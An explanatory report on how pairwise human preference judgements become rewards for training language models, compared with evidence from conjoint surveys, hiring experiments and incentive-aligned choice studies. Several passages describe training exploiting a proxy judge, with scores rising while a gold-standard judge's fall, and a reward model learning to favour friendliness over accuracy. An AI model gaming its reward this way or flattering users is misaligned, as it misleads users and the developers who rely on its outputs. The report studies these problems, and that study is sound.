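# How far forced pairwise choices reveal real preferences for reward modeling

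## What does a choice between two responses record, and how does it become a reward?

In a forced pairwise choice, a person must pick one of two options and cannot call a tie or reject both. Developers of language models have people read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the better one, then use thousands of these picks to train a model towards the kind of response that people choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) follows its use from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to the open-weight models of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen.

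Survey researchers used paired choices long before language models existed. Marketers ask people to choose between two products, and political scientists ask them to choose between two imaginary candidates. Both groups have had to ask whether these choices match what people value, and they have sometimes been able to check them against real purchases and votes. Their experience is useful for judging the data used to train language models, but only if choosing between products or candidates is similar enough to choosing between two responses, which depends partly on what each choice records.

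### From a comparison to a score

Wang and colleagues released a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that is a good example of the raw material. The prompts came from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, and two different language models from a pool of 17 responded to each prompt. Three to five raters then judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale that ran from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no midpoint, and explained their judgement in a sentence or two. (A rater is anyone whose judgement of model responses becomes data, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.) Raters could also say that neither response was valid, which a strict forced choice would not allow, but Wang and colleagues removed every comparison in which anyone did so.

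Each comparison is recorded only as a prompt, two responses and a number whose sign shows which response won. That number depends on the rater's instructions as well as the rater's taste. Wang and colleagues required raters of computer code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and required raters of responses in other languages to mark down any in the wrong language. A rater who follows such rules is partly reporting what the developer values. The raters also did not write the prompts, so they were usually judging responses to someone else's request.

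To turn picks into something a computer can maximise, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score s and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Solved for the scores, the same formula reads:

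s(A) − s(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose 75% of raters choose response A over response B. The odds are three to one, so the score gap is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives ln 9, about 2.20, which is twice the gap for 75%. Because gaps add up, if B also beats a third response C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, even if nobody ever compared them. The prediction may be wrong because people can prefer A to B for one reason and B to C for another, and a single scale cannot represent that difference.

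The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so it predicts the same choices whether A scores 1.10 and B scores 0 or A scores 101.10 and B scores 100. Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A high score is therefore no evidence that a response is good in any absolute sense. Two false answers to a medical question, one of them tidier, can produce the same gap of 1.10 as two correct ones. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters never compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. A reward model still scores responses to every prompt, but the choices give no basis for comparing those scores across prompts.

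In practice nobody computes scores pair by pair. Most pairs get a handful of judgements, and the responses that matter most are ones no rater has seen yet. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

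loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, P is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.29 if the model scores the chosen response 1.10 higher, and rises to 1.39 if it scores the rejected response 1.10 higher. Suppose 100 judgements are made of one pair, and 75 favour A. If the model scores A and B equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores A 2.20 higher, the average is 0.65, because each of the 25 judgements for B then has a large loss. The average is lowest, at 0.56, when A scores 1.10 higher. That gap corresponds to a three-to-one preference for A, so training to minimise the loss recovers the split in the judgements.

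With only one judgement per pair, that balance disappears. The loss on the pair keeps falling however wide the gap between the two scores becomes. The gap is limited only because the same reward model must also fit thousands of other comparisons, some of which went the other way. Its score for a response is therefore a guess based on the features of the text that were associated with winning in other comparisons. A gap of 1.10 can also arise because raters disagree with each other or because individual raters are inconsistent, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

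### From a score to a trained model

The reward model then takes the raters' place. The language model in training writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this over many prompts. They also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, which Lambert includes in the standard objective:

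average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty on it. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards texts that happen to score well but are unlike anything the raters compared.

This objective has an exact solution, which real training only approaches. The solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(s/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the missing zero point does no harm at this stage. For the pair above, a gap of ln 3 multiplies the odds of A against B by 3 when β is 1, and by 3^10, or 59,049, when β is 0.1. A three-to-one lean among raters can thus become near certainty in the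 trained model, depending on β, which has nothing to do with what the raters thought. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. The best-known such method, direct preference optimisation, is based on the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same penalty.

Errors in a reward model matter more when a language model is trained to maximise its score than when an analyst uses it to estimate what people want. If the reward model is slightly wrong, the analyst gets a slightly wrong estimate, but training favours the responses that the reward model overrates. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a controlled setting, where one judge supplied the rewards and a second, "gold-standard" judge stood in for the truth. When an ordinary language model supplied the rewards, the trained models'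 scores from it kept rising during training, while their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually began to fall. Both judges were machines, so the result is about optimisation rather than human raters, but training could exploit a gap between what raters pick and what people value in the same way.

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) contrasts RLHF with two alternatives. In one, a program checks the response against a known answer, which works for much of mathematics and programming. In the other, known as AI feedback, a language model judges the response. Lambert also treats human comparisons as one source among several. They matter most where no program can check the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot have no single correct answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*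 describes human or AI feedback as still the predominant way to train models on such tasks. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the workers it engages through data platforms in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not settle how well a comparison measures preferences. Most AI judges are language models trained partly on human choices, and they add biases of their own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which earlier datasets used in place of human raters, tends to favour its own responses. They also point out that the companies with the strongest models were still hiring human specialists to judge responses in 2025, which suggests that those companies did not think their models could fully replace human judges.

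### The same task in survey research

The most similar method outside AI is the conjoint experiment, a survey in which people judge options whose attributes the researcher varies at random. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, estimate that it is used in about 14,000 surveys a year. In the most common design, each respondent sees two profiles side by side, such as candidates or products, and has to choose one. Most respondents do this about five times, with new profiles each time.

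A small invented example shows what the researcher gets out of it. Two candidates for mayor differ in two attributes: whether they have held office before, and whether they support a new tram line. The computer draws both attributes by lot for each candidate. After many choices, the four possible profiles have won this often against a random opponent:

| Candidate | Supports the tram | Opposes the tram |
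|---|---|---|
| Has held office | 70% | 46% |
| Has not held office | 58% | 26% |

Candidates with experience won 58% of the time on average, compared with 42% for candidates without it. This difference of 16 percentage points is the attribute effect of experience, which the literature calls the average marginal component effect (AMCE). An attribute effect is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. Because a lottery decided who had experience, experienced candidates were no more likely than the others to support the tram, so the difference is due to experience alone.

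The figure for experience is still an average over different candidates. Experience added 12 points for a candidate who supported the tram and 20 for one who opposed it, so a different mix of candidates would have given a different figure. The figure also averages over people, some of whom may prefer a newcomer.

Clayton and colleagues point out that a choice between two profiles gives the researcher one piece of information, while separate ratings give two, because choosing the first profile is the same event as rejecting the second. Political scientists long entered each choice in their datasets twice, once for the winner and once for the loser, and then had to correct for the duplication statistically. The point applies equally to reward models. Because a choice records only a comparison, the Bradley–Terry scores lack a zero point.

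Conjoint experiments are a fair comparison for preference data because both ask people to choose between bundles of attributes. Ordinary survey practice, as textbooks teach it, is to ask about one thing at a time, so that no respondent has to answer two questions with one reply. Clayton and colleagues argue that real decisions don't separate the questions this way, since someone who likes a car but not its price must still decide whether to buy it. They say conjoint designs are usually more realistic because they keep this difficulty, though harder questions also produce more errors. A rater faces the same difficulty when one response is accurate but long-winded and the other is short and friendly but gets a date wrong, because a single choice has to cover accuracy, length and tone.

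The main difference is that a survey researcher assigns attributes at random, while the attributes of a model's response usually come bundled together, depending on which model wrote it. In the dataset of Wang and colleagues, the two responses to a prompt came from two different models, and a stronger model may write responses that are longer, more accurate and better laid out. If those responses win, we can't tell from the choices alone which of these qualities the raters preferred, and a reward model may learn to reward length when the raters cared about accuracy. A smaller difference is that a conjoint profile lists its attributes in a table, so every respondent knows that the candidate has held office, whereas a rater has to notice an error in a response and may miss it.

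Survey evidence is therefore more directly relevant to how people choose between bundles than to what a reward model infers from those choices, because that inference isn't protected by random assignment.

### Three standards for a real preference

We can only say that a choice fails to match a person's real preference if we have some idea of what that preference is. Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent prefers one profile in every possible pair, and that the recorded choice is sometimes the opposite. This assumption is convenient for statistics, but it does not define what would make one answer the true one.

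Economists traditionally separate stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do when they have options and must live with the result. They consider behaviour the better guide because people can say what they like without consequence. Lambert discusses revealed preference as part of the background to RLHF, and also the difference between a choice and the preference behind it. A rater's pick has the form of a choice, and the formulas treat it as one, but it is closer to a stated preference in that the rater does not have to live with the chosen response.

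A "real" preference can mean at least three things, and evidence about one does not settle the others. It can be what a person picks in a consequential choice, one whose result they or someone they care about has to live with. It can be what the person judges stably and on reflection, meaning the verdict they reach after a careful reading and would give again next week. Or it can be what leaves the person better off, whatever they chose or thought.

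Suppose someone asks a language model to review a job application letter. One response praises the letter and polishes a few sentences. The other says that the letter doesn't address what the employer asked for and should be rewritten from scratch. A rater with forty pairs to finish before lunch picks the first, which reads pleasantly and contains no mistakes. The applicant, who has to send the letter, might pick the second, but might also pick the first if the deadline is midnight. The applicant would then have made that choice with real stakes and could still regret it the next morning after rereading both responses. Neither the hurried choice nor the regret establishes which letter would have led to an interview, since the polished one might have succeeded if the employer only skimmed it.

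Some of these standards are easier to apply than others. Votes and purchases leave records, so researchers can compare survey choices with them. To learn people's reflective judgement, researchers have to go back to the same people and give them more time or more information. Benefit is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to follow people after they have used the response and agree on what counts as better off.

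## Do choices in survey experiments match the decisions people really make?

Researchers rarely have good behavioural benchmarks, which are records of real decisions that they can check a survey against. An election result shows who won, but not whether voters cared more about the winner's experience or accent. Researchers also seldom know what each voter had read or heard, so they cannot put the same information into a survey. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used a Swiss practice that nearly removed both problems.

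### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, with details such as age, education, country of origin and language skills. They accepted or rejected applicants one at a time in a secret ballot, and those with more yes than no votes became Swiss, with the right to vote and to stay permanently. Because voters decided on thousands of applicants, Hainmueller and colleagues could estimate how much each attribute changed the rejection rate. The estimates assume that the leaflet contained everything that mattered to voters, which would be wrong for voters who knew the applicant personally.

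Country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high rather than low level of education lowered the rate by about 3 points, and sex, age and years spent in Switzerland made almost no difference.

In 2014 the researchers drew a random sample of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and asked them to decide on invented applicants. They limited the comparison to respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the referendums. The invented applicants varied at random in seven attributes that closely matched the leaflets: sex, country of origin, age, years since arrival, education, language skills and degree of integration.

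Each respondent completed ten screens in one of five designs. In two designs, each screen showed one applicant, described either in a short paragraph like the one on the leaflet (a vignette) or in a table like a CV, and respondents accepted or rejected that applicant. In two others, each screen showed two applicants, again in paragraphs or in a table, and respondents decided on each separately, so they could accept both. Only the fifth design used a forced pairwise choice, in which respondents saw two applicants in a table and had to pick one for citizenship. The researchers later gave the same forced choice to students and staff at a large university in Zurich.

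The seven attributes produce 21 effects, such as the effect of coming from Turkey instead of the Netherlands. The table compares each design's estimates of these effects with those from the real votes. The F statistic tests whether all 21 differences could be due to chance, and a higher value means a worse match. The last column gives the correlation between real applicants' rejection rates and the rates predicted from the survey estimates. Predictions fitted to the votes themselves reached a correlation of only 0.58, so no survey could be expected to do much better.

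| Survey design | Mean error (points) | Largest error (points) | Effects significantly off, of 21 | F statistic | Correlation with real votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, verdict on each | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.55 | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 6 | 10.33 | 0.34 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, verdict on each | 3 | 15 | 4 | 3.52 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 7 | 3.91 | 0.29 |
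| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 9 | 3.64 | 0.26 |
| Forced choice, students and staff | 7 | 28 | 14 | 26.69 | 0.13 |

The closest match to the real votes came from respondents who saw two applicants in a table and could accept both. Their answers almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, and correctly showed that origin mattered a lot and the other attributes much less. The match is impressive because the survey took place more than ten years after the votes, and because respondents had a reason to hide discrimination by origin, which the Swiss constitution prohibits. Other polls suggest, however, that attitudes to immigration had changed little between the votes and the survey.

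The forced choice had more mixed results. It also produced about the right penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, and its predictions had the second-highest correlation with the real votes. But it overestimated the advantage of Swiss-born applicants by 21 points, and this error largely explains the high F statistic. Time in the country hardly affected the real votes. In the forced-choice data, being born in Switzerland roughly offset the whole penalty for Turkish origin, so a Swiss-born applicant of Turkish origin would have seemed to do about as well as a Dutch immigrant. This may be because a respondent who would accept both applicants still has to reject one, and may do so based on a difference that would not have mattered in the voting booth.

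The students and staff did the same forced-choice task, but their results were very different. Their answers showed no penalty for applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia, and penalties of 10 points for Germans and 8 for Austrians. These answers predicted the municipalities' votes poorly, though they may have been sincere and might be a fair guide to how a university would vote. Changing the respondents made a bigger difference than any change to the questionnaire.

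### Levels and attribute effects

None of the designs came close to the overall rejection rate. From the best design, Hainmueller and colleagues would have predicted that voters rejected about 21% of the real applicants, but the actual rate was 37%. Predicting how often people do something is a different task from predicting an attribute's effect. If politeness makes respondents equally generous to every applicant, the predicted rejection rate will be wrong, but the gap between Turkish and Dutch applicants will stay the same.

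A forced choice cannot measure the overall rejection rate, because exactly half of all applicants must lose. By coincidence, this fixed 50% was closer to 37% than the predictions from the other designs. Errors in the overall rate matter less for a reward model than for a referendum forecast, because generosity that applies equally to all responses cancels out in the Bradley–Terry model. Errors in attribute effects do not cancel out, so the reward model learns them.

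### Why two applicants worked better than one

The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but among respondents who read single paragraphs, no origin effect was distinguishable from zero. Hainmueller and colleagues think that respondents who saw two applicants at once took the task more seriously. As evidence, they report that 56% of those who saw pairs in a table and 63% of those who saw pairs in paragraphs accepted every applicant, compared with 70% and 72% of those who saw single applicants. Respondents who saw pairs also spent about 60% more time on the task, but did not complain more about its length or difficulty.

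Respondents who accept everyone dilute the measured effect of every attribute. Suppose origin changes acceptance by 40 points among the other respondents. The average effect will be about 18 points if 56% of the sample accepts everyone, and about 11 points if 72% does. That difference would shrink the origin penalty by roughly a third. The researchers saw a larger drop, so careless answers from other respondents may have contributed to it.

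Both pieces of evidence have a weakness, because people who saw pairs judged twenty applicants and people who saw single applicants judged ten. The people who saw pairs spent 60% more time overall but less time on each applicant. And a respondent who rejects one applicant in twenty at random has a 60% chance of accepting all of ten applicants, but only a 36% chance of accepting all of twenty. Some of the gap between 56% and 70% could therefore come from the number of applicants alone. Hainmueller and colleagues say they did not design the study to settle the question. Pairs may also have helped because an applicant's language skills are easier to judge next to another applicant's. On either explanation, getting people to weigh the attributes was more useful than copying the look of the real decision.

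### German employers and Turkish names

Employers are a harder test, because inviting someone to an interview takes time and money. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent one invented application to each of 3,002 German employers who had advertised apprenticeships. They randomly gave each applicant a German or a Turkish name. All the applicants had the Abitur, the school certificate that qualifies Germans for university, and some had begun a degree and dropped out.

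Eight weeks later the researchers invited the same employers to an online survey, without mentioning the earlier application, and 480 completed it. For each of eight applicants, employers read a shortened cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and rated how likely they were to invite that applicant. They then saw all eight together and decided whom to invite. This was a factorial survey, in which people judge randomly varied profiles without having to choose between them. Employers could invite everyone or no one, so the survey did not test forced pairwise choice.

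A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7.0 percentage points in reality but by only 0.1 points in the survey. Applicants who had dropped out of university were 2.8 points more likely to be invited in reality, though that difference could be due to chance, and 5.0 points less likely in the survey. Overall invitation rates were fairly close, at 54% and 59%, although the survey included some less qualified applicants. This is nearly the reverse of the Swiss study, where the levels were wrong but most attribute effects were right.

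Forster and Neugebauer had expected the survey to work better for education, because recruiters have no reason to be ashamed of caring about it. They had also expected better results from honest and careful respondents. They measured honesty with questions that tempt people to make themselves look good, such as whether they always stay objective in an argument. They measured care by the time spent on each profile and, separately, by respondents' attitudes to surveys. The penalty for Turkish names did not appear in any of these groups, nor when they looked only at the first profile each employer saw or only at recruiters who made the hiring decisions alone. They concluded that factorial surveys "are not suited for studying hiring behavior".

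### How comparable were the two experiments?

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the experiments differed too much to support that conclusion. The most serious objection is that they used different mixes of applicants. All the real applications described people with average grades and a middling social background. In the survey, grades and background ranged from low to high, and a quarter of the applicants had a school certificate below the Abitur. As with the candidates for mayor, a different mix can change an attribute's effect even if nobody's preferences have changed. By Pickett's count, only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles matched the real applications on grades, background and education, and employers saw 272 of those after profiles that didn't match.

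Grades and the lower certificate also had the largest effects on invitations in the survey, so they may have drawn attention away from names. Pickett adds that the names, photographs and level of detail differed, and that employers in the survey knew researchers could identify them. Some had also recently invited a fictitious applicant to an interview, without success.

Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that some of these differences are unavoidable. Respondents know they are taking a survey, and employers would have recognised the same names and photographs eight weeks later. The researchers deliberately added applicants with the lower certificate because such people compete for these jobs in reality. When they adjusted the survey results for first names or photographs, the effect of a Turkish name stayed close to zero, although the photographs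 had some influence on invitations.

Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth (2025), in *Too Soon to Dismiss?*, reanalysed the same data and report that the original results do not hold up in every robustness check, and that effects differ between occupational fields. This could matter because the fields had different weights in the two experiments. Administrative jobs made up 42% of the real applications and 50% of the survey profiles, and electronics jobs made up 22% and 13%. Forster and Neugebauer had tried to rule out such differences by comparing only the employers who took part in both experiments, and the match did not improve. But that comparison included only 480 real applications. If half of them had Turkish names, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points either way, too wide to reliably distinguish a seven-point penalty from none.

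Pickett's argument weakens any claim about why the survey failed. It is less effective as a defence of using surveys to predict behaviour, because researchers who do so rarely know the exact mix of applicants that employers face. Forster and Neugebauer also cite earlier studies with similar results. Pager and Quillian found that employers who said on the telephone that they were open to hiring people with criminal records did not act accordingly, and Wulff and Villadsen found ethnic discrimination in real hiring but not in a survey. Pickett objects to the telephone study too, because people find it hard to remember a long description read aloud. Surveys can evidently miss an attribute's real effect on hiring, but nobody has yet separated the effect of asking a hypothetical question from the effect of asking about a different set of applicants.

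### Norms and costs

Möller and Petzold (2026), in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, suggest why some surveys predict behaviour much better than others. They reviewed 16 studies that compared survey answers with real behaviour in areas including hiring, deviant behaviour, digital privacy and companies' regulatory compliance. They classified each study by how strongly social norms push people towards a respectable answer and how costly the real behaviour is. When costs were low or norms weak, surveys often identified the attributes that influenced behaviour, even though they overstated how common the behaviour was. When norms were strong and costs high, surveys were wrong about both how common the behaviour was and how the attributes affected it.

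This fits the two main cases fairly well. Swiss voters and German employers were both under pressure not to discriminate by origin. But a voter gives up very little by voting, while a firm has to spend time on each interview. A recruiter who can see only a few people has to turn some away, and a vague doubt about a foreign name may be enough to decide who. In a survey, a respondent can invite one more applicant without having to interview them.

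The education result fits the framework less well. No strong norm forbids recruiters from caring whether an applicant dropped out of university, but the survey was wrong about that too. Möller and Petzold classify whole studies rather than single attributes, so a study of discrimination counts as a case of strong norms even when no strong norm applies to one of its attributes. They also developed the framework from studies whose results were already known. There were 16 of these across five or more areas, which leaves only a few for each combination of norms and costs. The framework will be more convincing if someone uses it to correctly predict the outcome of a new comparison.

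### Right direction, wrong size

A survey can correctly show which attributes people like and still be wrong about how much they like them. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) examined this problem for nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, meant to influence behaviour without banning anything or paying anyone. The researchers took five field studies of nudges, each from a different area of life, wrote four styles of hypothetical scenario for each, and ran the resulting 20 experiments with 16,114 participants. The scenarios nearly always gave the right direction of the effect, but the estimated size varied so widely that the researchers consider such estimates unreliable for weighing a policy's costs against its benefits.

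The sizes of preferences also matter for a reward model, because it has to trade one attribute off against another. Suppose that users, choosing for themselves, would prefer an accurate response to one with an error 75% of the time, and a friendly response to a cold one 60% of the time, if everything else were equal. In Bradley–Terry terms, accuracy is worth ln 3, or 1.10, and friendliness ln 1.5, or 0.41. If the two simply add up, a friendly response with an error should beat a cold but accurate one only a third of the time. Now suppose that raters also choose the accurate response 75% of the time, but choose the friendly one 80% of the time. Friendliness is then worth ln 4, or 1.39, and the friendly response with the error wins 57% of the time. A model trained on these raters' choices would learn to put friendliness before accuracy, even though the raters prefer the same attributes as the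 users.

### Predicting health choices

Health researchers have compared survey predictions with what the same people later did. They use discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between treatments or services with different attributes, often with the option of taking neither. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined six studies and found that 75% of their 844 predictions were correct.

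The errors went mostly in one direction, with people saying yes in the survey more often than they did in reality. In pooled estimates, the models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who took up a test or treatment, but only 34% of those who declined. The same kind of error in levels made Swiss respondents look too generous.

Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, updated the analysis with ten studies. The share of correct predictions hardly changed for people who took up the offer, at 89%, but rose to 52% for people who declined. Some of this improvement comes from three papers by a single research group, and without them the second figure falls to 39%. Results varied greatly between studies. In a 2019 study of flu vaccination in the Netherlands, the model correctly predicted the choices of 94% of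 both groups. In a study of a short counselling session on alcohol in Thai pharmacies, the model correctly predicted only 28% of the people who took part.

High accuracy can be misleading when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Zhang and colleagues include a Dutch study of bowel cancer screening by Huls and de Bekker-Grob, whose model correctly predicted the choices of 90% of 568 people. But 520 of them went for screening, so guessing that everyone would go would have been right 92% of the time. The model identified only 3 of the 48 who didn't go. A reward model that usually agrees with raters could have a similar problem if raters nearly always prefer one kind of response.

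These studies mainly test whether a person will accept an offer. For reward modelling, it would be more useful to know whether people make the same trade-offs between attributes in a survey as they do in life, but Zhang and colleagues found no study that had tested this. The closest evidence comes from a Dutch study of how patients choose a hospital. Researchers predicted from the survey choices that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would go to a hospital known for its high quality of care, but only 21.7% did. For cataract surgery, the figures were 53.6% and 34.4%. Many patients went to a nearby hospital instead. They may have cared less about quality than their survey choices suggested, or they may not have known which hospital was better when they had to choose.

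One small study also compared forced choices with more flexible answers. Linley and Hughes surveyed 41 people in Wales who help decide which new medicines the health service should pay for, and used their answers to predict the real decisions. The forced-choice model and the flexible model were each right 64% of the time. The forced-choice model was slightly better at predicting approvals (68% against 64%) but worse at predicting refusals (55% against 64%). With so few people, this is weak evidence that forcing a choice makes predictions better or worse.

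### Which of these conditions does response labelling meet?

None of these studies asked people to judge a language model's responses, so applying their results to raters takes some guesswork. Still, the conditions under which surveys matched real decisions give a rough idea of which ratings to trust.

Preference datasets most obviously fail the condition of matching the people, since raters like those of Wang and colleagues mostly judge responses to other people's requests. An expert programmer may prefer a terse answer that would leave a beginner stuck. The expert's choice then predicts the beginner's no better than the Zurich students' choices predicted those of the Swiss voters. A company can do better by showing its users two responses to their own question, but the users who bother to choose may not be typical. Asking the same people is also not always enough, since the German survey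 went wrong even though the researchers had asked the same employers.

Raters have better information in one respect than respondents in any of these surveys, because they read the actual response, while the Swiss respondents read descriptions of people who did not exist. But users know things that raters don't, such as what they have already tried, and they soon find out whether the code runs. Users also usually see only one response. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, use a formal model to explain how attention and salience (how much something stands out) can make an attribute's effect in an experiment differ from its effect in real life. Showing two responses side by side may draw attention to a difference in length or layout that a user reading one of them would never notice. Seeing two applicants made the Swiss answers more accurate, but that survey's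 table gave every attribute the same prominence, whereas in a written response headings are easier to notice than a wrong date.

The risk of acting on a response depends on what the user asked for. Someone who wants a birthday poem risks almost nothing by using a bad one, and a rater's choice between two poems is probably close to the user's own. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine, or how to answer a letter from a landlord, may face serious consequences from acting on the response. The rater faces no consequences in any of these cases. Survey researchers can give respondents a stake by carrying out one of their choices, a method called incentive alignment, but that is hard to arrange when the advice is for a stranger. If Möller and Petzold are right, raters' choices should be a better guide to users' choices for poems than for medicines, especially where norms are also strong.

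Norms are weak for most requests, such as explaining photosynthesis. They are stronger when one response flatters the user, makes a crude joke or takes a political side, because a rater may reject in public what they would enjoy in private. Raters also work for someone who can read their answers and has often given them written rules, so they are closer to the identifiable employers in the German survey than to voters with a secret ballot. If a developer wants the respectable answer rather than the tempting one, these ratings may serve its purpose well, but they are no longer good evidence of what users would choose for themselves.

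## What changes when a choice has consequences?

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the difference between what people choose when the choice has no consequences and what they choose when it does. The German hiring study could not isolate this bias because the survey differed from the real applications in more than its stakes. Marketing researchers and experimental economists can isolate it more easily because they can offer everyone the same products and randomly select who has to pay for what they choose.

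### How much people overstate

Researchers often measure hypothetical bias through willingness to pay, the most someone would pay for a product. They can get the hypothetical figure by asking, but for the real figure they need a procedure that rewards honesty, such as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, published in 1964. A participant states the most they would pay for a mug, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the participant must buy the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale.

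Suppose the mug is worth $6 to the participant. If they say $8, they overpay when the drawn price falls between $6 and $8. If they say $4, they miss a bargain when the price falls between $4 and $6. At any other price, the result is the same as if they had said $6, so they do best by stating the true value.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product or service. The hypothetical figure was 21% higher on average, so someone who would really pay $10 would say about $12.10. The gap was wider for expensive products and for specialty goods, which buyers put more effort into finding and comparing.

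Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias in estimates of willingness to pay was about 10 percentage points larger for indirect methods, such as conjoint experiments, than for direct questions. In a conjoint experiment, price is one attribute among several, and the researcher infers willingness to pay from people's choices. Marketing textbooks have often recommended this over asking people directly what they would pay, and many researchers expected it to be more accurate because it is more like shopping. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, and Schmidt and Bijmolt could adjust for only some of those differences, so the 10 points may not be due to the method alone. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people reveal their true preferences simply because they are choosing between options.

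People may care less about price when no money will change hands, and this alone can inflate estimates of what they would pay. Suppose someone's choices imply that a pair of headphones is worth 5 units more than buying nothing, and that each dollar of the price takes off 0.5 units. The implied willingness to pay is $10. If the same person cares a little less about price in a hypothetical choice, the headphones are still worth 5 units, but each dollar might take off only 0.4 units, which raises the estimate to $12.50.

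### Dinner in a Chinese restaurant

*Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) reports the best-known test of incentive alignment, an experiment in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Diners made a series of choices between dinner specials. For some, the choices were hypothetical, as in an ordinary conjoint experiment. The others knew that the researchers would pick one of their choices at random and make it binding. They could not tell which choice would count, so it made sense to treat each one as an order for dinner.

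The researchers used the choices to estimate what each diner liked, then used those estimates to predict a choice they had left out. For diners with binding choices, the actual pick was among the two highest-ranked specials 59% of the time, compared with 26% for the others. In a second experiment with snacks, the figures were 36% and 16%.

Diners whose choices were binding were also more sensitive to price, and their preferences varied from person to person in different ways than the hypothetical group's did. Carelessness alone should have weakened the influence of every feature of a meal on the hypothetical group's choices. The systematic difference suggests that the stakes also changed how diners traded features off against each other, which collecting more hypothetical choices would not correct.

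The average gain across many such experiments is much smaller. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, combined 134 effect sizes from 34 articles with 12,980 participants and found that incentive alignment raised the hit rate (the share of choices predicted correctly) by 12%. If that is a relative gain, a model that was right 50% of the time would be right 56% of the time. The gain was larger for services and durable goods than for goods such as food, which makes the restaurant result look unusual. It also grew with the probability that a choice would be carried out.

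Most of these tests compare one choice with another made soon afterwards. In *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis*, Wlömert and Eggers (2016) checked which of their respondents had signed up for a new service five months after its launch. Incentive alignment had made the predictions more accurate, but so had giving respondents a separate chance to say they would not buy.

Real stakes do not always make people's answers better predictors of their choices. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, asked people to value foods and then to choose between pairs of them. Liking ratings with nothing at stake predicted the choices as well as liking ratings with real incentives, and better than willingness to pay with real money. People know how much they like a snack, but may find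 it hard to put a price on one. Stakes give people a reason to answer honestly and carefully, but that helps little if the question is awkward or if they already had no reason to be dishonest or careless.

### What a one-in-a-hundred chance does

In theory, even a tiny chance that a choice will be carried out is enough reason to answer honestly, because if it is carried out, a dishonest answer can only leave the person worse off. But a tiny chance gives little reason to make an effort. If reading the options carefully would lead to a choice that is $3 better, careful reading is worth $3 when the choice is certain to be carried out but only 3 cents when the chance is one in a hundred. Someone facing the smaller chance may answer honestly after a quick glance.

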